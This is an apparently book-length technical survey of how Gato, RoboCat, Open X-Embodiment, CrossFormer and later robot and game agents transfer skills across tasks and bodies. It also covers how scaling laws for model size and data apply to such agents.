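DeepMind left four tasks out of Gato's training data, each from a different domain. For each task, it compared four versions of a 364-million-parameter network, which was smaller than Gato to save computing time. One version had trained on all of Gato's data, one only on data from the new task's domain, one only on text and images, and one had no earlier training. DeepMind then fine-tuned every version on the new task with between 1 and 1,000 demonstrations. *A Generalist Agent* reports a different pattern of results for almost every task.

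| Held-out task | Best version | Effect of text and images alone |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart (Control Suite) | all data, then same domain | no benefit |
| Assembly with a simulated arm (Meta-World) | all data, slightly ahead of same domain | harmful |
| Collecting apples in the right order (DM Lab) | all data and same domain about equal | helpful |
| Boxing (Atari) | no earlier training | no benefit |

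The pole and assembly tasks give the best support for Gato's hypothesis, because data from outside the domain improved results beyond what data from inside it achieved. The gain most likely came from other control tasks. Text and images alone did not help with the pole task and made assembly worse, whereas several of Gato's control domains simulate jointed bodies with the same physics engine. A version trained on all the control data without text or images would have tested this directly, but DeepMind did not include one in its comparison.

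In DM Lab, training on other levels alone brought the score close to the maximum of 19, so more data could hardly have helped. Text and images were useful here, although they contain no actions. DeepMind attributes this to DM Lab's fairly natural-looking scenes, which let a network apply what it learns from captioned photographs.

Pretraining gave the worst results on Boxing, where the network with no pretraining seemed to do better than all three pretrained ones, including the one pretrained on other Atari games. DeepMind suggests that Boxing looks too different from everything else in the data. It also cites earlier research that found transfer between Atari games difficult because their visuals, controls and strategies differ so much. But NitroGen, which was trained on more than 1,000 games, learned new ones faster than a network trained from scratch, so transfer between games need not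 always be difficult.

Small gaps in these results are uncertain because the scores come from only one pretrained model for each mixture of data, although DeepMind repeated the fine-tuning with three sets of demonstrations. On assembly, the model pretrained on all the data led narrowly at every number of demonstrations, but a second pair of pretrained models might have shown a different gap.

Adaptation also required more than demonstrations. DeepMind tested each network after every 100 of the 10,000 fine-tuning steps, with ten runs each time, and reported the best average over five consecutive tests. Choosing when to stop therefore took about 1,000 runs of the task for each network, which is easy in a simulator but would take considerable time and effort on a real robot. DeepMind could not simply have used prediction error on held-out recordings instead, because it found that this error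 did not correlate well with a network's score.

All of these gains came from fine-tuning. DeepMind also tried prompting Gato with a demonstration of a new environment, without changing its weights, but in early tests this was not significantly better than giving it no prompt. Training on hundreds of tasks therefore made Gato easier to retrain for some new ones, but did not enable it to learn a new task from an example in its prompt, as large language models can.

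### Block stacking after fine-tuning

DeepMind ran a similar comparison on simulated block stacking, using the five sets of unfamiliar shapes from the robot benchmark, and added a version trained only on the Control Suite, which contains no block stacking. This time the network trained only on stacking did best overall. After fine-tuning on one episode, it matched an agent trained with CRR, the method that gives more weight to better-than-usual actions, and with more episodes it beat that agent.

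The Control Suite network also did better than the network trained on everything, both before fine-tuning and after a large amount of it. DeepMind concluded that Gato may not use what it learned from text when it adapts to robotics. The result differs from those for the pole and assembly tasks. The other domains may have added little here because the stacking data already covered the right robot and goal, and only the shapes were new.

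On the real robot, DeepMind fine-tuned the full-size Gato on recordings of an expert agent stacking the test shapes. Gato matched the expert's success rate with only 10 episodes, or 200 seconds of robot time. It exceeded the expert with 100 to 1,000 episodes, and its success rate fell slightly with 5,000. Gato had already learned to stack from about 15,700 real episodes and 387,000 simulated ones in its main training, so the 10 episodes only had to teach it the new shapes.

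In a harder test, the robot had to stack the blue object on the green one instead of the usual red on blue. Someone steered the real arm with a 3D mouse to record 500 demonstrations, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes. DeepMind fine-tuned Gato on a mixture of these demonstrations and simulated episodes of the new task, with the simulated episodes making up 10%. Gato then succeeded in 60% of its attempts, while a network trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200. That network usually moved towards the blue object and occasionally got it on top of the green one, but it almost never left a stable stack.

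The difference between 60% and 0.5% shows that Gato's earlier training helped very much, but not which part of it helped, because Gato had already trained on hundreds of thousands of stacking attempts and the other network had not. A network pretrained on stacking alone would have made a fairer comparison. DeepMind later came close to this with RoboCat-lim, a model of Gato's size trained only on building structures with robot arms. After fine-tuning on the same 500 demonstrations, it succeeded 88% of the time.

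Bousmalis and colleagues point out that Gato, unlike RoboCat-lim, had the extra simulated episodes of the new task but had never trained on the objects used in it. RoboCat-lim also received a picture of the finished stack as its instruction and used a different image encoder. Its higher score shows that a model can learn the new goal very well without Atari and caption data, but given these differences, it doesn't prove that such data held Gato back.

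### The same design trained on one domain

Another way to measure how much sharing one network across domains hurts performance is to train Gato's design on a single domain. DeepMind did this for the 51 standard Atari games, with a network as large as Gato. This specialist beat the average human in 44 games, while Gato did so in 23. In the other seven, the agents that supplied the training recordings were also below the human average, so the specialist beat the average human in every game where its data contained play that good.

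DeepMind suggests that a larger Gato might do better, but the gap could also come from less training on Atari. Only 9.5% of Gato's training sequences came from the standard Atari games, so a specialist trained for the same number of steps would have trained on about ten times as much Atari data. However, Gato made about 40 passes over those recordings, which makes it less likely that the difference in training explains the whole gap.

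For Meta-World, DeepMind trained a much smaller specialist, with 79 million parameters, on all 50 tasks. It completed 96.6% of its attempts, averaged over 500 runs of each task. This success rate is not directly comparable with Gato's 87.0%, which measures the reward Gato collected relative to an expert's. An agent that always finished, but more slowly than the expert, could have a success rate of 100% and a lower score on Gato's measure. The two models also learned from different experts and had access to different information about the simulated world.

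The Meta-World specialist is more useful evidence about tasks that share a body. It succeeded more than 96% of the time at basketball, at picking an object out of a hole and at pressing a handle from the side, while Jack of All Trades almost always failed at all three. GEA also learned such tasks, but it has about 90 times as many parameters.

### RoboCat: Gato's architecture with robot data only

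RoboCat, DeepMind's most direct follow-up to Gato, kept Gato's size, architecture and most of its tokenisation but dropped the games, conversation and captions. It was trained on 240 tasks and fine-tuned on another 13. Most of the 253 tasks involve building with blocks, lifting objects, or placing them in and removing them from a bowl, a set of pegs or a toddler's shape-matching toy.

In this count, changing the robot, objects or colours makes a new task. Stacking a red object on a blue one with a real Sawyer arm makes up 92 of the tasks, each with different shapes. The data is still varied, though in a different way from Gato's. It comes from simulated and real arms with different sensors and controls, and the experiments used 36 real robots and 134 real objects.

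RoboCat's instruction is an image of the finished task, so it can learn even from a failed attempt if the last frame of the recording is used as the goal. For example, a failed attempt to stack two blocks can teach it how to leave them side by side. For successful recordings, the training also used final images from other successes at the same task, so that the model would learn to achieve the result without copying the exact position of every object.

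The model's success varied widely across the real-robot tasks in its training data. It lifted gears in 94% of attempts and removed them from pegs in 97%, but it lifted fruit and vegetables in only 54%. It built towers in 23% of attempts and inverted pyramids in 17%. Human operators steering the arm also struggled with the pyramid, succeeding in only 52% of attempts.

#### Stacking scores with and without other domains

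Bousmalis and colleagues compared RoboCat with Gato and the stacking specialist BC-IMP on the version of the stacking benchmark where the training data includes the test shapes. All three ran on the same robots under the same conditions.

| Success rate, % | Triplet 1 | Triplet 2 | Triplet 3 | Triplet 4 | Triplet 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCat | 87 | 70 | 82 | 93 | 68 | 80 |
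| BC-IMP | 75 | 61 | 74 | 95 | 88 | 79 |
| Gato | 58 | 59 | 81 | 96 | 96 | 78 |

The models' averages differ by only one or two points, which could easily be chance even with several hundred attempts each. Training on other domains thus made little difference to Gato's average. The models differ far more on individual triplets, where Gato was 29 points behind RoboCat on the first and 28 points ahead on the last. Their strengths may depend on which recordings each model learned from.

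#### Evidence of transfer between robot tasks

The test of transfer compares the full RoboCat with RoboCat-lim, which trained on 98 structure-building tasks. The full model trained on those and many others. It did better on the 98 shared tasks, which suggests that sharing the network with more tasks did not harm its performance on them. After practising lifting real fruit and vegetables, it was also better at learning to put fruit in a bowl and take it out again. More training data probably explains part of the advantage, but extra data of the wrong kind could have lowered the scores instead.

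RoboCat-lim showed some transfer between robots without fine-tuning. It could stack one set of shapes with a simulated Sawyer arm after seeing that set only with a simulated Panda arm. It also stacked blue on green with the simulated Panda but not with the simulated Sawyer, so transfer was unreliable even between two similar arms.

A more demanding test used a KUKA arm with a three-fingered hand. Each of its actions has 14 numbers, compared with at most seven for the robots in the training data. RoboCat-lim could not control it without fine-tuning. After 500 demonstrations, the full RoboCat lifted a gear with it in 56% of attempts, and after 1,000 it did so in 86%. Of 59 set-ups that started from networks pretrained on images, the best two did very poorly on the fine-tuning tasks when trained on the same demonstrations. Experience with other robot arms therefore helped with a new one, but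 only when combined with hundreds of demonstrations from the new arm.

Fine-tuning did not always work as well. After fine-tuning on 1,000 demonstrations with the shape-matching toy, RoboCat inserted the pieces only 13% of the time, although it learned to remove them 82% of the time.

#### The self-improvement loop

Fine-tuning produces a model that is good at the new task and may have become worse at the old ones. RoboCat's developers used a loop to bring new skills back into the generalist:

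1. A person steers the robot to record 100 to 1,000 demonstrations of a new task.
2. The developers fine-tune a copy of the generalist on them.
3. The copy practises on real robots and records its attempts. A separate network judges from camera images whether each attempt succeeded.
4. The developers add the demonstrations and the new recordings to the old data and train a new generalist on everything.

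This is close to what Schmidhuber proposed in 2018, except that the copy starts from human demonstrations instead of learning purely by trial and error. The robots also had to reset their own workspace between attempts, so the developers paired tasks that undo each other. For example, after one policy puts a gear on its peg, another removes it.

The developers tested the loop by training two smaller models on four new tasks. Both learned from 500 human demonstrations of each task, and one also learned from the robots' own recordings. The model with the extra recordings did better on all four tasks. The developers completed only one full round, and people decided when data collection started and stopped, so the experiment does not show that the improvement can continue indefinitely.

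The final generalist mostly matched or beat the fine-tuned copies that had gathered its data. The blue-on-green task appears to be an exception, since RoboCat-lim reached 88% after fine-tuning on it and the final generalist reached only 45%. The test conditions may have differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a network sharing its weights among 240 tasks can do much worse at one of them than a copy fine-tuned for it.

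### Pooling data from many kinds of robot

RoboCat's robots all worked in the same kind of cage in DeepMind's laboratories. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023), a much wider collaboration, tested whether data from other laboratories also helps. It combined 60 datasets from 34 laboratories into a public collection of more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. The experiments used the nine kinds of robot arm in the collection at the time.

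Open X-Embodiment trained two existing robot models on the pooled data. RT-1, which has 35 million parameters, became RT-1-X, and RT-2, which has 55 billion, became RT-2-X. RT-2 is a vision-language-action model, meaning a robot policy built on a model that has already learned from images and text. Both models take a camera image and a written instruction and output seven numbers that specify how to move the gripper.

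Pooling data helped most where a laboratory had little of its own. On five small datasets, RT-1-X's average success rate was 50% higher than that of the same network trained on each dataset separately. On four of the five, it also beat the method the laboratory had developed for its own robot. On large datasets, RT-1-X, a small model, did worse than the same network trained without pooled data.

| Success rate | RT-1, this robot's data only | RT-1-X, pooled data | RT-2-X, pooled data |
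|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX arm at Stanford | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| WidowX arm at Berkeley | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Google's robot | 92% | 73% | 91% |

Data from other robots could thus help or hurt the same network with the same kind of training, depending on how much data it had from the target robot. O'Neill and colleagues attribute the losses to RT-1-X's small size. RT-2-X avoided these losses, but it clearly beat RT-1 in only one of the three settings, and its advantages include web pretraining as well as more parameters.

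The most convincing RT-2-X experiment tested Google's robot on skills that appear in Bridge, a dataset recorded with the WidowX arm, but not in the robot's own data. RT-2, trained on the Google robot's data, succeeded 27.3% of the time. RT-2-X succeeded 75.8% of the time, which fell to 42.8% when the researchers left Bridge out of its training. About two thirds of the gain therefore depended on recordings from a robot with a different body. This is stronger evidence for transfer than anything in Gato's results, because it traces specific skills to one dataset.

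The pooled data did not help with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, where RT-2 scored 62% and RT-2-X 61%. O'Neill and colleagues did not test robots missing from the training data, and they had no rule for predicting when transfer would occur.

#### Arms, wheels and legs in one model

All the robots in those experiments were arms. *Scaling Cross-Embodied Learning* (Doshi, Walke and colleagues, 2024) extended the range to single and paired arms, wheeled robots, a four-legged robot and a small quadcopter. Its model, CrossFormer, has 130 million parameters and was trained on 900,000 recordings of 20 kinds of robot. It uses one transformer for all of them, with a separate output layer for each of four kinds of action, such as the 14 joint positions of a pair of arms or the next point on a wheeled robot's route.

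In the controlled comparison, CrossFormer matched the same architecture trained only on the target robot's data. Combining data from such different robots therefore did no harm, but it brought no large benefit either. This is better evidence that one network can control many robots than that data from one robot helps another. Replacing several networks with one still saves engineering work, even if walking data doesn't improve control of an arm.

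In earlier work, Yang, Glossop and colleagues did find that navigation data can help with manipulation. They trained one policy for an arm, a quadcopter, a four-legged robot and a mobile base. Doshi and colleagues explain that this approach relies on a resemblance between the two tasks. A camera on an arm's wrist records much the same motion as a camera on a robot driving forward, and Yang, Glossop and colleagues matched the two sets of actions by hand so that the network could use the similarity.

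Forcing robots into a common format can reveal what they have in common, but it can also discard information that one of them needs. On the *CrossFormer* project's web page, Doshi, Walke and colleagues report success rates about three times as high as this earlier model's on complex navigation and manipulation tasks, and suggest that its matched format sometimes hindered it.

Success rates also don't measure much of the work needed to use a shared model on a new robot. Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, examined 21 systems and groups of methods to find what work remained. Usually someone still has to match the model's outputs to the new robot's controller or make the robot's contact with objects reliable. Safe stopping and recovery after a failure was not the main remaining problem in any of the 21, which they interpret as a sign that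 research has hardly reached that stage. They conclude that it is still unclear which of these problems more data or larger models will solve.

### How varied the training has to be

In a grid world, researchers can change an agent's body while keeping everything else the same. *Making Universal Policies Universal* (Hoepner, Kuric and van Hoof, 2025) did this in BabyAI by giving agents different sets of moves. One agent could not turn right, for example, and another could step diagonally. One shared network, the planner, generated the next few views an agent should see on the way to its goal. A small separate network for each agent then chose the actions that would produce those views.

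They pooled small datasets from six kinds of agent and compared the result with training on a single agent's data. In a simple task of walking to an object, the average success rates were:

| Training data for the planner | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One agent's small dataset | 75.3% |
| Six agents' datasets, kind of agent not given | 76.0% |
| Six agents' datasets, available moves given | 85.0% |
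| One agent's dataset, as large as the six combined | 91.5% |

Adding five more datasets from the same agent raised the success rate by 16.2 points, while adding five from agents with different bodies raised it by 9.7, or 60% as much. But the planner got almost none of this benefit unless it had information about which moves were available.

The planner did badly with kinds of agent that were missing from its data. In a version of the task with several objects, it succeeded 89.2% of the time with familiar agents but 54.1% with new ones, even when it was given a list of their moves. When Hoepner and colleagues replaced the six kinds of agent in the data with 6,595, keeping the total amount of data the same, success with new agents rose to 90.6%. With only six kinds of agent, the planner had little chance to learn what the list of moves meant.

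The same idea has worked on real robots in a single domain. Ai, Dai and colleagues, in *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, trained one walking policy on about 1,000 computer-generated bodies, split about equally among humanoids, four-legged robots and six-legged robots. The policy then controlled real robots without further training. By comparison, RoboCat had trained on only a few kinds of arm, so its complete failure on the KUKA arm before fine-tuning is unsurprising. Gato had trained on 38 simulated walkers with different limbs, more variety than RoboCat had but far less than either of these experiments used.

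Task variety has a similar effect. In *Gym-V*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on one category of visual puzzles at a time, then tested it on puzzles from six categories. Training on perception puzzles, such as mental rotation and pattern completion, improved scores in all six. Training on geometry puzzles lowered scores in three, including a fall from 7.5 to 4.1 on multi-step puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. They suggest that the geometry tasks were too alike. The model could often read an answer off the picture, a habit that fails on puzzles that require several steps.

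They also trained the model on one game at a time. Its score on FrozenLake, in which a character crosses a grid without falling into holes, rose from 0.3 to 45.3 after training on Minesweeper and to 97.7 after training on FrozenLake itself. The model began near zero, so some of the gain from Minesweeper may have come from learning to take turns and give valid answers. The other games gained much less from one another.

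#### Text and pictures as a starting point

These experiments varied the robots, puzzles or games within a fairly narrow field. Gato's mixture also included domains that have almost nothing in common, and the evidence that such data helps is much weaker. The clearest benefit is in vision, since text and images helped Gato in DM Lab, where it had to recognise things on a screen, but not in the pole and assembly tasks, where it received numbers.

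Open X-Embodiment compared 5-billion-parameter versions of RT-2-X with and without pretraining on web images and text, and found a more dramatic difference. Pretraining raised the success rate from 0% to 48.7% on skills borrowed from the other robot, and from 1% to 47% on tests with unfamiliar objects and surroundings. A network this large can hardly learn to interpret images from robot recordings alone, so the comparison exaggerates what web data would add to a smaller model. Still, it agrees with the results for GEA, whose pretrained image encoder accounted for most of its advantage.

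The same experiment tested whether to keep web data in the mixture during robot training, as Gato did with its text and images, and found little difference. The borrowed skills scored 44.4% with the web data and 48.7% without it, while the tests with unfamiliar objects scored 52% with it and 47% without. The web training that mattered for controlling a robot came beforehand. Continuing to train on web data may matter more for a model that also has to converse, as SIMA 2 reports.

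### Skills in the wrong setting

Skills can also transfer to tasks where developers don't want them. *A Generalist Agent* gives the example of fighting behaviour from an arcade game transferring to the wrong context, and calls for new research on the safety of such transfer. Its experiments include no such incident. Gato is also unlikely to transfer a game's fighting moves directly to a robot, because button presses and motor commands use different tokens, and a robot cannot carry out a button press. Confusion is more likely between tasks that share a body, as Jack of All Trades' results on Meta-World suggest.

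A command that suits one robot can be wrong for another. Bousmalis and colleagues warn that transfer between robots could lead to undesired movements, such as driving a motor too hard, and their own robots used a controller with built-in safety mechanisms. In Open X-Embodiment's shared format, for example, the seven numbers stand for positions on some robots and speeds on others, and the coordinate systems also differ, so the same output can produce very different motions.

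Hoepner and colleagues measured a harmless version of this problem. When their planner did not know which agent it was planning for, it could propose moves the agent could not make. The success rate of the agent that could not turn right fell from 82.7% with its own small dataset to 61.7% with the pooled data. The agent that could also step diagonally improved slightly, from 70.5% to 73.1%, presumably because it could carry out more of the plans.

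In Gym-V, a model may have learned a strategy in one game that hurt it in another. After training on FrozenLake, the model's score on 2048, a game of sliding and merging numbered tiles, fell from 0.2 to −2.5. Training on 2048 itself raised the score only to 6.2, so the drop was large for that game. Meng and colleagues believe the model had learned to make cautious, local moves, which suit a character crossing thin ice but not a puzzle that requires rearranging the whole board. They inferred this from the scores, and comparing the model's moves before and after training would test it better.

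The risk is smaller when the input identifies which kind of robot the network controls. In CrossFormer, each kind of action has its own fixed place in the input sequence, so the network doesn't have to infer from a camera image whether it is steering an arm or a wheeled robot. Doshi and colleagues note that images from the two can look alike when the arm's only camera is on its wrist. Gato had no such fixed places and had to infer the kind of robot from its observations and prompt.

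## Scaling experiments: what more parameters and more data buy

DeepMind kept Gato small enough to control a robot in real time, and expected larger models to do better once hardware allowed. *A Generalist Agent* cites "scaling law trends" in its conclusion and predicts that performance on every task, including dialogue, will rise with more parameters, data and computation. Its main evidence is a comparison of three model sizes. Later studies of game agents and robots tested wider ranges of model size and data, and found that the benefit of a larger model depends heavily on the data.

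### What a scaling law is

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model's error falls as some resource grows. The usual form is a power law. If $C$ is the computation spent on training and $L$ is the loss (the error that training minimises), then

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-c}.$$

$E$ is the error that no amount of training removes, for example because the experts are partly unpredictable. Researchers fit $A$ and $c$ to their results. The exponent $c$ sets how quickly the rest of the error shrinks as computation grows. If $c$ is 0.1, ten times the computation cuts the rest of the error by about 21%, and halving it takes about a thousand times the computation ($2^{10}$). On a graph with logarithmic axes, $L - E$ forms a straight line, which researchers extend to forecast the loss of larger models.

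The formula has three constants, so it can match most sets of three falling points exactly. Only more points can show whether it is right, and they should cover a wide range. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that some trends for language models hold over more than seven orders of magnitude. Each point should also be the best result for its budget, which means training models of several sizes. The data should be mostly new to the model, because repetition changes the relationship. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) cites work on language models in which up to four passes over the same data made little difference. The most convincing test is to predict the loss of a larger model, then train that model to check the prediction.

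### Gato at three sizes

DeepMind trained networks with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters on the same data; the largest is Gato. During training, DeepMind measured each network's average expert score, giving every control domain equal weight, and plotted it against the number of tokens processed. For the same number of tokens, a larger network always scored higher. Multi-Game Decision Transformers, the 2022 project that trained one network on 41 Atari games, also found that scores rose with model size.

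Gato's results show a trend but do not establish a scaling law. DeepMind fitted no exponent, and three model sizes spanning a factor of 15 could not have confirmed one. Expert scores are also harder to extrapolate than losses because they level off as a network approaches its experts' performance. Pearce and colleagues cite earlier work showing that rewards do not generally follow power laws.

Comparing networks after the same number of tokens also favours the largest one, which does about 15 times as much computation per token as the smallest. With the computation used to train Gato, DeepMind could have trained the smallest network on about 15 times as many tokens. The plot does not show whether that network would have scored higher than Gato.

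The comparison also doesn't support all of DeepMind's prediction. It covers only control tasks, so it provides no evidence about dialogue. All three networks learned from the same collection of recordings, so the comparison doesn't show what a larger collection would add. Every task was in the training data, so it doesn't show how the networks would do on new tasks.

The 79-million-parameter network was large enough to learn difficult skills. DeepMind's Meta-World specialist, which had the same architecture and size, completed nearly all of its attempts. The small generalist had to learn 596 control tasks, plus text and images, with the same number of parameters. Larger models may therefore do better largely because they have more parameters to share among many tasks, in which case a model trained on fewer tasks would gain less from added size.

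#### Why a lower loss may not mean more success

DeepMind reported scores instead of losses because, according to Gato's model card (a standard summary of a model's properties), loss on held-out recordings did not correlate well with success on the held-out tasks. A scaling law predicts loss, but a robot's user wants to know how often the robot will stack the blocks. Even a perfect forecast of loss would not show this if loss and success are only weakly related.

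Pearce and colleagues argue that loss is a good guide to performance when a model rarely sees the same data twice. They reanalysed an earlier study in which cloned agents played Atari games and NetHack, a dungeon game. In every game, the correlation between loss and score was stronger than −0.94, so agents with lower losses almost always played better. They suggest that the weak correlations in other studies come from small, fixed datasets, where some overfitting may slightly improve an agent's performance while worsening its loss on held-out recordings.

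That could explain DeepMind's finding, since fine-tuning made many passes over at most 1,000 demonstrations of each task. Gato's main training also repeated some data heavily, including the standard Atari games. But the strong correlations come from simple games with skilled demonstrators. On a robot arm, a small error can knock over the whole stack, so loss may be a worse guide to performance there, even with plenty of fresh data.

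### Size and learning from a few demonstrations

DeepMind also fine-tuned all three sizes on simulated block stacking with unfamiliar shapes. Larger networks generally needed fewer episodes to adapt. The largest matched the expert after only 10 episodes, as on the real robot, while the smallest was clearly worse than the other two.

The exception was the 364-million-parameter network, whose performance dropped after fine-tuning on a single episode. DeepMind attributes this to overfitting, which is easy to believe. Its usual fine-tuning run processes 10,000 batches of 64 sequences, or about 655 million tokens, and a stacking episode has about 63,000 tokens. If DeepMind used the same schedule here, the network trained on that episode about 10,000 times. It is less clear why the largest network, which had even more capacity to memorise the episode, did not overfit in the same way.

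DeepMind suggests that larger networks can make better use of what they learned from their varied training data. But a larger network had probably also learned the original stacking task better. The experiment doesn't separate this head start from faster learning. That would require comparing networks of different sizes that stacked equally well before fine-tuning.

Bousmalis and colleagues also compared model sizes, using RoboCat-lim, the version of RoboCat trained only on building structures. On simulated tasks, the model with 1.18 billion parameters had a success rate 6% to 21% higher than the one with 364 million, depending on the kind of task. The smaller model was only slightly worse at stacking two objects but much worse at building pyramids and towers.

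The full RoboCat showed the same pattern. A 364-million-parameter version trained on all its tasks stacked about as well as the large one. At building pyramids it did at least as well as networks trained for that task alone, but at building towers it did worse. A benchmark of only easy stacking tasks would have greatly understated the value of a larger model. Results from two sizes are too few to predict what a model ten times as large could build.

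### Scaling laws for agents that copy people

Pearce and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, fitted actual scaling laws to agents. Their main dataset was 8.6 years of human play in *Bleeding Edge*, a video game in which two teams of four fight each other. They studied behaviour cloning and world modelling, which predicts the next image. For each, they asked how the best model size $N$ and the best amount of data $D$ grow with the computation available:

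$$N \propto C^{a}, \qquad D \propto C^{b}, \qquad a + b \approx 1.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.5, the best way to use a hundred times as much computation is to train a model ten times as large on ten times as much data. According to *Physical AI*, Hoffmann and colleagues found this equal split for language models in 2022. If $a$ is 0.32, the model should grow about fourfold and the data about 23-fold.

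The researchers used two methods to estimate $a$. The direct method finds the model with the lowest loss at each budget and fits a line through those models. The other fits a single formula to all the training curves:

$$L(N,D) = \frac{N_c}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{D_c}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

This works even when the models have not trained long enough for the direct method, but it relies on the formula being right.

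| Task and input | $a$, direct method | $a$, formula |
|---|---|---|
| World model, 256 tokens per image | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| World model, 540 tokens per image | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Behaviour cloning, 540 tokens per image | – | 0.32 |
| Behaviour cloning, one vector per image | 0.66 | 0.47 |

Behaviour cloning with 540 tokens per image is the setup closest to Gato's, and its scaling law was the hardest to fit. Models with more than 2 million parameters were still improving when the experiment ended, so the law could not be fitted directly. One reason is that the model had to predict only the actions, which made up 16 of every 556 tokens, or about 3%. The share in Gato's stacking data is similar, at five in 157. Actions also carry less information than images, because the same action can have different purposes. For example, a player may walk forward to chase an enemy or to escape one.

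The researchers tested this explanation by training tiny language models on Shakespeare. When they scored only the last of every 16 characters and reduced the possible answers to two groups, $a$ fell from 0.63 to 0.15. The tokenised agent also does hundreds of times as much computation per action as an agent of the same size that reads each image as one vector, so even a small tokenised model can learn complicated behaviour, given enough data.

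Pearce and colleagues conclude that data should grow much faster than model size for tokenised agents, but that model size should grow faster than data when each image is encoded as one vector. The second conclusion is less certain because it relies on the direct estimate of 0.66, while the formula gives 0.47, which would mean growing the two almost equally.

The estimate for tokenised agents is also shaky. The paper gives best sizes of 2 million parameters for a budget of $10^{18}$ operations and 11 million for $10^{19}$, which imply an exponent of about 0.74 instead of 0.32. Gato's budget was about 370 times the larger of these, and extrapolating to it from 11 million parameters gives a best size of about 70 million with an exponent of 0.32 and nearly 900 million with 0.74. Gato's data was very different, so neither number is a recommendation, but the gap shows how uncertain such a forecast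 would be.

The forecast for world models was much better. The researchers trained a model with 894 million parameters, using ten times as much computation as in the experiments behind their fit. The best model size and amount of data agreed well with the prediction. They did not run this test for behaviour cloning or measure how well their agents played.

Driving provides some evidence that better predictions also lead to better control. *Physical AI* lists a 2025 study of 500,000 hours of driving in which loss followed a power law in computation. Performance also improved in tests where the model's own actions affected what happened next. In the study, the best model size grew 1.5 times as fast as the amount of data, another sign that no single ratio of model size to data suits every kind of agent.

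### Larger models and datasets for robots

The largest robot experiments come from companies. In November 2025, the start-up Generalist AI announced GEN-0, a family of models trained on 270,000 hours of real manipulation, compared with about 87 hours of recordings from the real stacking robot for Gato. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports that a 1-billion-parameter model's error in predicting actions on a task kept out of training soon stopped falling, while the error of models with 6 and 7 billion parameters continued to fall.

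It also reports a power law for the error after fine-tuning, where $D$ is the amount of earlier training data:

$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Unlike the general formula, this one has no constant $E$, so the error would approach zero with enough data. The error can't keep falling toward zero indefinitely, because people do the same job in different ways and no model can always predict which way they will choose. The formula may still be accurate within the range the company measured.

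In Generalist AI's tests on real robots, models with more pretraining also succeeded more often after fine-tuning on only 5.6 hours of data for the tasks being tested. Success reached 99% in some cases, but only when the company combined the full pretraining dataset with more than 550 hours of task data. It has since trained a successor, GEN-1, on what it describes as half a million hours of data.

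In *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), the electronics company Xiaomi varied data and model size separately. It trained a model with about 5 billion parameters on 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of recordings people made with hand-held grippers. It also trained models with 2.6, 5.1 and 10.5 billion parameters on the full 20,000 hours. More data and more parameters both reduced the error on held-out recordings. Data made the bigger difference, but the comparison somewhat favours it, because data grew eightfold and model size only fourfold. With the two smallest datasets, the error fell and then rose again during training as the model overfitted.

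These results may be compatible with GEN-0's. Xiaomi's smallest model was more than twice the size of the GEN-0 model that stopped improving, and it learned from far less data. Extra parameters may help little until there is more data than a smaller model can absorb. O'Neill and colleagues saw something similar in Open X-Embodiment, where training on pooled data hurt a 35-million-parameter model's performance on large datasets but did not hurt a 55-billion-parameter model's.

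*RoboJEPA* (2026) tests how well scaling curves predict the performance of larger models. It concerns world models for robots, and compares four formulas fitted to models with 22 million to 2 billion parameters. The best at predicting the error of models with 4 and 8 billion parameters was

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{\alpha - \gamma \ln C}.$$

Here the exponent changes as computation grows, so the line on the logarithmic graph bends. A straight line fitted to the smaller models would have given a worse forecast. But the researchers used the two largest models to choose the formula, so they would need an even larger one to test it independently.

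#### A much larger pretrained model

Robot developers can also add parameters by starting from a larger model already trained on images and text. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared six such models with between 2 and 552 billion parameters. They kept each model frozen and trained an action-producing network of the same design on the same robot demonstrations. The table gives average success rates for five of the six models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, and on LIBERO-PRO, which changes the objects or surroundings without retraining the policy.

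| Pretrained model | Parameters | LIBERO | LIBERO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 2 billion | 90.7% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2 billion | 91.2% | 29.3% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 8 billion | 93.7% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | 32 billion | 93.6% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 96.1% | 45.1% |

Larger models did slightly better on familiar tasks. Under changed conditions, the largest model, with 552 billion parameters, was far ahead, but the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did worse than the 2-billion one, so size alone does not explain the results. The largest model also comes from a different family and was trained differently. It uses only some of its parameters for each token, and the robot policy runs only the first half of its language network. The experiment shows that this model is a very good starting point, but does not isolate the effect of its size.

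A larger pretrained model can also reduce the number of demonstrations needed. On one group of LIBERO tasks, the largest model succeeded 87.8% of the time with 10 demonstrations per task, while the 2-billion-parameter Cosmos model reached 85.6% with 50. But Cosmos was the weaker of the two small models on these tasks, and the other, Qwen, reached 90.4% with the full set of demonstrations.

More demonstrations still made a large difference. In simulated kitchens that were not in the training data, the smaller models succeeded 22–26% of the time with 30 demonstrations per task and 43–46% with 100. The largest model's success rate rose from 30.7% to 54.9%. The extra demonstrations added about 20 points or more, while the largest model led the best smaller one by about five points with 30 demonstrations and nine with 100.

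### Parameters, hours and variety

A larger robot dataset usually contains more hours of recordings and also more homes, objects and tasks. Studies that increase all of these together cannot show which one helped. For example, *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports that its robot model, LingBot-VLA, succeeded more often as its training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. The study was meant to scale both the volume and the diversity of the data, so the gain does not show how much the extra hours alone helped. The GEN-0 results have the same problem.

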